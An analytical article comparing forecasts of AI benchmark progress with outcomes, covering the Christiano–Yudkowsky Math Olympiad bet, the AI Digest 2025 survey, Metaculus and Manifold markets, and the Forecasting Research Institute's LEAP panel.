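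The experts' greater accuracy on AI may reflect optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Experts expected facilities to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts thought the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall to $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

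The MMLU question also partly required forecasters to predict when a lab would announce a score it already had, a problem that skill could not fix. One participant did not answer the question because he already knew GPT-4's result, many months before OpenAI published it.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which high-school students write full proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Human graders give up to 7 points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. About 8% of contestants win gold. Epoch AI (2025) notes that full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, while the other years required full marks on five.

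Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI risk, had disagreed publicly about how suddenly AI would advance, and they chose the Olympiad as a test. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's February 2022 summary of their predictions. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

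Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. This was silver-medal level, although AlphaProof took up to several days. On the Manifold market about the bet, the probability of gold fell from 82% in May 2025 to 45% shortly before the July contest.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of its Gemini model.

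| Forecast | Made in | Chance of gold | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | −2.53 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | at least 16% | −1.83 or better |
| Manifold | May 2025 | 82% | −0.20 |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 45% | −0.80 |

The superforecasters were the most pessimistic, even though they finished forecasting eight months after Christiano and had seen Minerva. Yudkowsky's forecast in the bet was better than Christiano's, but the result is only modest evidence about their underlying disagreement, because both thought gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should favour Yudkowsky by about two to one afterwards.

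The market fell before the contest even though AI was improving. Traders could see only the models that the labs had shown. Some doubted that AI could solve combinatorics problems, which often need an original idea, or finish within the time limit. The best public language models could reliably solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 US Olympiad, which has the same format.

Just before the contest, Epoch AI published an article that gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. Epoch AI thought a language model would probably solve about three problems, and gave only a 5% chance that one would solve the third or sixth problem or find a really creative solution. Both language models solved the third problem. An AI winning gold was no great surprise by then, but hardly anyone expected a general-purpose language model to do it.

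A gold medal is also a rather unstable measure of difficulty. Epoch AI points out that the cut-off depends on how well the students do, and that problems that are hard for students may be easy for AI. Both systems would have missed gold if they had scored one point less, even though their mathematical ability would have been almost the same. Neither solved the sixth problem, so the harder event, which Christiano had given a 4% chance, did not happen in July.

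### What counted as gold

The bet took its definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for AI systems to compete at the Olympiad, which required developers to make their system open-source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this could make a prediction fail even if the technology existed, so he applied his 16% to the capability alone. Neither winning system would have met the open-source condition. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's announcement, in which Alexander Wei said the company had no plans to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Wei also recalled that he had predicted much less progress in 2021.

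Shortly before the contest, Christiano posted detailed rules for conceding the bet on the Manifold page:

- The AI may write formal or ordinary proofs, but has to submit a single final proof for each problem.
- Only complete solutions count.
- It gets 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- The developers must have chosen the system before the contest and can't adjust it after seeing the problems.
- A company may grade its own proofs if its conclusion looks defensible.

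The last rule mattered because the two labs used different graders. OpenAI hired three former Olympiad medallists, while the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs. Under Christiano's rules, both labs' results could count. Kalshi's real-money market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, instead named the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets to verify the result. Neither group of graders was on that list, so a trader who correctly predicted how well the AI would do could still be unsure of the payout.

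Traders on Manifold also argued at length about which Olympiads should count. Early in 2025, some wanted to run OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 problems and settle the market if the models reached gold. Others replied that a model built after a contest might have seen the solutions in training. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. He later wrote that he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a far higher probability if they could attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

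Yudkowsky, however, had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, and the market's title used the same date. A lab could build a system before July, test it on the contest and announce the result months later. The market also resolved only when Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success, so it could stay open long after the medals were announced. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, avoided this by requiring reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. It stood at 52% in one snapshot before the contest, close to the 45% on the bet.

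On Metaculus, a question's conditions changed the expected date by months or years. A 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) lists two related questions, with median dates of 10 January 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model and 21 June 2026 for gold by an open-source AI. For the main prize, which XTX Markets offered, forecasters gave a 17% chance to 2025 and 35.8% to 2028 or later. The mathematics was much the same in each case, and the later dates reflected doubts about whether anyone would release such a system and enter it under the prize's rules.

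The open-source question dates from March 2021. In July 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's review noted that the question's expected date had moved from ten years away to seven after the first surprises on MATH. The question was still open in November 2025, four months after the two labs reached gold level, and its median forecast was 28 August 2026, according to a list on a page by qumeric (2022) about the programming Olympiad. That date is more than a year after AI had solved Olympiad problems, so using it to measure their difficulty would overstate how hard they are for AI.

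### Slow trends and new methods

A common explanation for the misses is that forecasters assumed AI would keep improving as slowly as before. On MATH there was little history to extrapolate in 2021, because the benchmark was only months old, but the MATH paper had reported that larger models scored only slightly better. Anyone who treated this as a guide to future progress would have predicted a slow rise like the one forecast on Hypermind.

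The XPT teams' written arguments about the arrival of advanced AI, which Hadshar lists, also fit this explanation. When some forecasters pointed to recent progress, others replied that this gave the last few years too much weight relative to the longer history. Teams also argued that returns might diminish, that training data might run out and that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. These arguments were about general AI, not MATH, but the same people forecast both.

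Extrapolating trends can still produce good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a simple algorithm that continued the current trend did better than individual forecasters across all the XPT questions that had resolved, partly because many of them were about quantities that change slowly. Steinhardt's successful 2022 forecast was also largely an extrapolation, but it used a record that now included Minerva's jump and allowed for progress to slow down.

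Other benchmarks would have been a better guide in 2021 than MATH itself. A commenter on Steinhardt's review cited LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage. Its best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. One example chosen afterwards is weak evidence, but the benchmark histories that Steinhardt's group looked at in 2022 also often showed a large early gain. A forecaster who knew this could have given a score of 50% on MATH a realistic chance without knowing how anyone would achieve it.

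New methods were clearly important. Minerva's largest version had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and scored 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion. The smaller version still got about 43%, with far fewer parameters than GPT-3's 175 billion. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than size, such as training on mathematical text and having the model reason step by step. As the MATH paper predicted, scale alone wasn't enough. The better methods arrived within 18 months, though many readers had taken the prediction to mean that progress would be slow.

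Christiano thought the most likely route to Olympiad gold was a theorem prover that wrote formal proofs, in a year with a low cut-off and few hard combinatorics problems. That describes AlphaProof's near miss in 2024 quite well. In 2025, however, OpenAI's team used general-purpose methods. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team credits reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good answers) and giving the model more computing power while it works on a problem.

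Christiano also thought he had misjudged the problems. At first he said gold was significantly more than five years away. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at actual Olympiad problems and medal cut-offs, although AI had made no progress in the meantime. He considers this a typical case of people overestimating how hard tasks in their own field are for AI. Public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he did not think this misjudgment was the main reason for his final estimate of 8%.

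Forecasters may also have underestimated how much labs would spend. According to Planned Obsolescence, both experts and superforecasters in the XPT expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence itself predicted in 2023 that a training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The XPT experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussions. Expecting budgets to grow so slowly would have lowered the XPT forecasters' benchmark forecasts too.

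## The AI Digest survey of 2025 benchmark scores

In 2021 forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by about 6 points in under a year, and it rose by 43. At the end of 2024 a different group made one-year forecasts for five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey and came much closer. Their median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems. But OpenAI announced a much higher FrontierMath score while the survey was still open, and without that news the FrontierMath forecast would have been far too low.

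### The respondents

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited people mostly through X, its newsletter and its staff's networks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering the data. Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

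According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four out of five of them had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

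These views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The MATH forecasters of 2021 and the superforecasters in the XPT expected too little progress, and a crowd with these beliefs was unlikely to make the same mistake. The crowd's good result is therefore weak evidence that forecasters in general have improved.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups (p = 0.39). Someone who expects human-level AI later could still forecast high scores if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of general ability.

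### Five forecasts and their results

The combined forecast is the median of the respondents' medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The starting scores below are those the first respondents saw.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
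| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking tasks from professional competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems with checkable answers | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Dividing the actual gain by the expected gain makes the five benchmarks comparable. A ratio of 1 means the score rose exactly as much as forecast. The ratio was 0.78 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.02 for FrontierMath, 1.06 for RE-Bench, 1.35 for OSWorld and 1.74 for Cybench. For MATH in 2022, it was above 7.

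Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. The forecast was 12.6 points below the corrected result, a bigger miss than on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents disagreed about why OSWorld was hard. Optimists thought the obstacles were engineering problems that labs could solve by spending more time on them. Pessimists thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, a weak point of language models. Epoch AI thinks the pessimists overstated this, because a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

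Respondents could also add an 80% interval to each forecast, and about four in ten did. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The intervals were much better calibrated than those in the Metaculus tournament, which were too narrow. However, there were only five results, and hundreds of intervals for the same result tend to be right or wrong together.

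The respondents were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had mixed success forecasting the risk ratings OpenAI gave its own models.

### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Respondents thought AI would nearly solve SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and remain far from solving Cybench. Their median forecasts for the two benchmarks differed by 26 points, but the actual scores differed by only one. The same people forecast both benchmarks in the same weeks, so a mistaken view of the general pace of AI can't explain why they misjudged the gap.

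A few dozen respondents gave reasons for their Cybench forecasts. Some wrote that the benchmark was hard, without extending the existing trend or explaining how they chose a number. The tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the fastest professional team took from 2 minutes to 25 hours to solve one. Other respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high scores, but Anthropic did publish one. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had reimplemented from the original 40.

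The survey also gave respondents an outdated record score of 35% as a starting point. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know at the time that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

Respondents who gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed well suited to programming. They added that labs were competing for the top score and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the result wasn't closer to 90%. Faulty tasks probably don't explain the gap, since estimates put them at only 5% to 10% of the benchmark.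 But the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks, so a single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to score 88%.

Here, too, the starting score may have misled people. OpenAI reported 71.7% when it announced its o3 model in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and the survey allowed only one. The best score that counted was 62%. Going from 62% to 88% means solving more than two thirds of the remaining tasks, but the step looks modest to anyone who starts from 71.7%.

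### Benchmarks that labs advertise

Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a new model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on it. A lab that cares about a test can train its models on similar tasks or adapt the software around the model to the test's format. Forecasters who expect this should choose an earlier date for a given score, even though the tasks are no easier.

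In the earlier example, AI gained 6 units of ability a year and needed two years to pass a test 12 units away. If labs' special efforts on that test add 3 units a year, AI should pass it in 16 months. The eight-month difference comes entirely from the labs' priorities, so someone who reads dates as difficulty estimates would wrongly think the test easier than an equally hard one that labs ignore.

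The meaning of a high score then depends on how the labs got it. Practice on thousands of programming problems may make a model better at programming generally, in which case the ability really did come early. But gains from adapting to the test's format would disappear on a slightly different test. A forecast of the score alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The incentive can also fade. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers began to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, as scores on SWE-bench Verified approached the ceiling. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python. Anyone forecasting the last few points on an old benchmark therefore also has to guess whether labs will still be trying to raise their scores on it. On Metaculus' *When will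 models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), fifteen forecasters expected AI to reach 90% by 7 January 2026. A week before that date, the record was still nine points below 90%.

Guesses about labs' behaviour seem to have made the survey's forecasts worse. Some respondents raised their SWE-bench forecasts because labs advertise that benchmark, and the median forecast was too high. Some lowered their Cybench forecasts because they expected labs to hide their scores, and the median was too low. Only a small minority of respondents gave written reasons, so these adjustments may not fully explain the medians.

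### FrontierMath and o3

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians created the problems, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a computer checks it. Epoch AI designed the problems so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

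Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at the problems and called them exceptionally challenging. But Epoch AI describes roughly a quarter of the original problems as undergraduate level, half as graduate level and a quarter as research level. The survey asked about these original problems, which make up Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI added the harder Tier 4 in the summer of 2025.

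OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. The connection became public on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3.

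OpenAI said that o3 had scored 25.2%, when no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set after the announcement, so nobody had used it to check the result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems outside the holdout set and 42% of those in it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the holdout set had only 53 problems, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of ten points.

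The survey's organisers listed o3's score as 24%, because their rules did not allow an AI to spend more on computing than a human would cost in wages. OpenAI hadn't said what o3 cost to run. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the organisers estimated the cost per problem at two levels of performance:

| Score | Cost of o3 | Cost of human work |
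|---|---|---|
| 8% | $7 | $200 |
| 25% | $1,200 | $1,000 |

They assumed that the logarithm of each cost rises in a straight line with the score. If x is the fraction of the way from 8% to 25%, the costs are equal when

7 × (1,200 / 7)^x = 200 × (1,000 / 200)^x

This gives x ≈ 0.95, or a score of about 24%. They had first estimated o3's costs at $20 and $10,000, which gave a score of roughly 16%. The starting score that later respondents saw therefore depended partly on a guess about OpenAI's spending.

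### How much the announcement explains

The AI Futures Project counts 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, of whom 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. According to Epoch AI, the first group's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result, and the second group's was about 10 points above it. These differences imply a median of roughly 10% for the first group, which o3 had already passed before 2025 began, and roughly 50% for the second.

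The overall median of 40% combined the early and later forecasts. If nearly all the early forecasts were below 40%, the middle of the 413 forecasts comes after the 138 early ones and about the lowest 69 later ones, which is the lower quartile of the later group. The near-perfect figure therefore depended on how many people happened to answer before 20 December. If the survey had closed the day before, its FrontierMath forecast would have missed in the same way as the forecast for MATH in 2022.

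Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, answered on 13 December, a week before OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath. Cotra did not foresee that score, but reports in Planned Obsolescence having overestimated progress on nearly every other benchmark.

The later group had much better information but still missed by about 10 points, this time by forecasting too high. Epoch AI thinks they reacted slightly too strongly to o3. Part of the problem was that OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's own tests, which often give lower scores. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported in April that the released model had scored lower in Epoch AI's test than OpenAI had originally stated. An article on BusinessGhana puts the score in Epoch AI's test at about 10% and quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI might have used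 a more powerful setup, more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch AI later reported a highest score of 18.7% for o3. If the later group had started from that score and added the same 26 points, it would have forecast about 45%.

The date of the deadline also helped make the forecast accurate. In mid-October 2025, the best single run Epoch AI had seen scored 29%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), so a forecast of 40% for that date would have been 11 points too high. By then, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all runs, so much of the later rise could have come from solving the same problems more reliably. In December, OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, close to the final 40.7%.

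The benchmark also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another five. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The 40.7% probably understates how much of the intended mathematics AI could do at the end of 2025, because some of the apparent difficulty came from errors in the test.

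RE-Bench is better evidence of the crowd's skill because there was no comparable jump during the survey, although respondents were also generally more optimistic about it after o3. However, the final RE-Bench score came from five of the seven tasks and from a model that may not have been the best available.

### The same questions with a handful of forecasters

The survey's questions also appeared on Metaculus, where few people answered them. In early 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had 15 forecasters and a median of 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. The same question later had 22 forecasters and an estimate of 42.4%. The actual result was 40.7%, which was below the lower quartile from early 2025 and 1.7 points below the later estimate.

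The seven additional forecasters probably did not cause the whole drop. Suppose that the combined forecast were a simple average of everyone's probability curves and that the original 15 had kept theirs. Assuming a bell-shaped curve, the original forecast had about 12% of its probability below 42.4%. Even if the seven had put all of theirs below that point, the combined share would have been

(15 × 0.12 + 7 × 1) / 22 ≈ 0.40

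which is still less than half. More likely, some of the original forecasters changed their minds, or their forecasts lost weight as they aged. In a group this small, a few people revising their answers can move the estimate by many points.

Sampling error is also large in small groups. If individual forecasts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the median of n forecasts is about 1.25σ/√n. If σ is 20 points, the standard error is about 6 points for 15 people and just over 1 point for 400. The 15 forecasters predicted scores about 16 points higher than the survey respondents who had seen o3's score, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The 15 were probably also more bullish.

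Two small groups also disagreed about SWE-bench Verified. Five people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* had a median forecast of 79.8%. In February 2025, ten people answered another version, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), which came from a group of AI safety students at Harvard. Their median was 94.2%. The interquartile ranges did not overlap, as the first ended at 85.4% and the second started at 90.5%. The first group's median was almost exactly right, but a reader at the time had no good way of knowing which group to trust.

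Small crowds can still forecast well. The eight people who forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) and the ten on its *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) came closer to the results than the hundreds who took the survey.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Early Metaculus median | Later Metaculus estimate | Result |
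|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 82.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

The comparison may favour Metaculus, because its forecasters could keep updating after the survey had closed. The Metaculus estimate for Cybench rose by 12 points as the number of forecasters went from eight to nine, while the estimate for OSWorld barely moved. The later estimates are all within two points of the results, but late in the year forecasters can mostly infer the results from the latest scores, so the accuracy of these estimates doesn't show how hard anyone thought the benchmarks were beforehand.

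A larger crowd reduces sampling error, but its members still react to the same news. Manifold's original FrontierMath market grouped all scores from 30% to 100% into one range. That range became nearly useless after o3, so Manifold opened a new market with finer ranges. An early snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a 38% chance of a score of at least 65% and only a 6% chance of one below 35%. A later snapshot, with 113 traders, shows a 57% chance of a score below 35%. The result fell between 40% and 45%, a range that had a 12% chance in the first snapshot and 9% in the second.

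## The LEAP panel: experts, superforecasters and the public compared

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, chose the forecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), pays them, and has surveyed them about once a month since June 2025. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so readers can compare the groups directly. By contrast, AI Digest's survey was open to anyone who came across it, and several of the matching Metaculus questions had ten forecasters or fewer.

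All three groups expected much slower progress on FrontierMath than AI made. The median expert expected the record score to be 75% at the end of 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

### The panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers and contributors to leading models. The superforecasters come from a list kept by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts. The public group is mostly people who had put a lot of effort into earlier studies.

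| Group | Members | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Not everyone answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

About 28% of the experts who accepted the invitation had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. About 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for these differences by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting barely changed the results.

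Panellists give probabilities for events, and a median with lower and upper quartiles for most quantities, such as a benchmark score. They see the resolution criteria and the latest known value, explain their reasoning in writing, and can win prizes for accuracy. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The median expert forecast is therefore the middle of a wide range of opinions, and many experts would reject it.

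Because the panel is permanent, the institute can also ask the same people a question again. It did this in April and May 2026 with a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average had risen by 0.20 in nine months and the superforecasters' by 0.39, on a scale where 8 means an impact like electricity's and 9 means one like agriculture's.

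### The question about scenarios

The first wave of the survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report on the survey originally misreported as the chance of that scenario happening.

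Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard compares predicting that share to predicting what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on the answer, so a forecaster who sees a 51% chance of an eruption might reasonably answer 100%.

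A blogger explored the consequences in more detail (titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*). Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share r of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a share w will wrongly choose "rapid" anyway. The share the panellist should expect is

p × r + (1 − p) × w

If r is 90% and w is 20%, figures that titotal uses in a similar example, a panellist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress should answer 36%. Someone who answers 23% sees only about a 4% chance. The 36% is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities, and it is the best answer under squared error, which the institute uses for scoring. Under absolute error, the first panellist should answer 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

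Few panellists probably did this calculation during a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Since nobody knows which question each person answered, the 23% is very hard to interpret.

The institute corrected the report within weeks, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the design itself, arguing that they can count votes in 2030 but can't objectively score an opinion about which scenario came true. They also said the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal largely accepted this.

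Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Calling this "slow" may lead panellists to treat it as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought AI had already got that far.

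The benchmark questions avoid both problems, because they ask directly for a score.

### Forecasts for FrontierMath

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its panellists what the record score on FrontierMath's original problems (Tiers 1–3) would be on three dates. The record shown to them was 19%, set by OpenAI's o4-mini in April.

| Date | Median expert | Median member of the public | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
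| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | |

Murphy and colleagues report that the superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The first result was not a great surprise for the typical expert, whose upper quartile was 41.3%, but it was above the public's typical upper quartile of 35%. The 2026 score was far above what either group expected. At least three quarters of the experts had given a median forecast of 90% or less for the end of 2030, and AI passed 90% more than four years before then.

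Respondents to AI Digest's survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, at least five months before the LEAP panel answered. The different starting scores they were shown may explain part of the difference between the forecasts. AI Digest showed its later respondents 24%, an adjusted version of the score OpenAI announced for o3, while LEAP showed its panel the 19% from Epoch AI's own tests. The median expert expected the record to rise by 12 points by the end of the year. Google's Gemini 2.5 raised it by 10 points in August, just after the panel had answered.

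In their written reasons, panellists disagreed about how fast models would improve and whether labs would work on the benchmark, as well as how hard the mathematics was. Optimists pointed to MATH, where scores had risen from 7% to 90% in about three years. Some pessimists doubted that language models had the creativity for advanced mathematics, or thought that the fastest part of the S-curve was over. Others doubted that labs would care about the benchmark, and one wrote that scores after 2028 would depend entirely on whether labs found it economically useful to keep improving on it. A low forecast made for that reason is weak evidence of how hard the problems are.

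The official answer for the end of 2027 could still be lower than 94%. If Epoch AI changes the problems, LEAP's rules call for a test on the version from April 2025. That version contains the errors Epoch AI corrected in 2026, and a correct solution gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong. If nobody can run the old version, the institute will settle the question with at least three outside experts.

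### Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro

In LEAP's fourth survey wave (November and December 2025), panelists forecast the record score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

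The score is very imprecise, however. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem is worth 6.7 points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. A 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different problems in total. The highest score on so few problems can rise just because more models try them.

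The benchmark's maintainers also replace the problems over time, and a new set could be harder for later models. But the LEAP question is about the highest score, so the institute expects it to resolve at 33% or more. Even if GPT-5.2's score was partly luck, the median expert's forecast for 2026 was too low.

### Who was least wrong

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, ranks superforecasters and the public as the most mistaken. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, someone would have forecast well by assuming that whatever these leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months.

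Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in all three groups. Todd reports that the record was already 53% at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

Todd reports having forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. LEAP did not ask about the end of 2026, but its first date was 1 January 2026, so the 32% may have been a forecast for the end of 2025. In that case it was about nine points too low, almost the same as the median expert's error. If Todd's date is right, the forecast was already 62 points too low by September.

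The gap between experts and the public is the best-supported part of the ranking. Experts gave higher forecasts than the public for all three FrontierMath dates, and scores so far have exceeded both groups' forecasts. The evidence that experts did better than superforecasters is much weaker. The two groups made similar FrontierMath forecasts, and superforecasters have sometimes expected faster progress than experts. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030. Company leaders did not answer LEAP's questions, so Todd compared their looser public statements with numerical forecasts.

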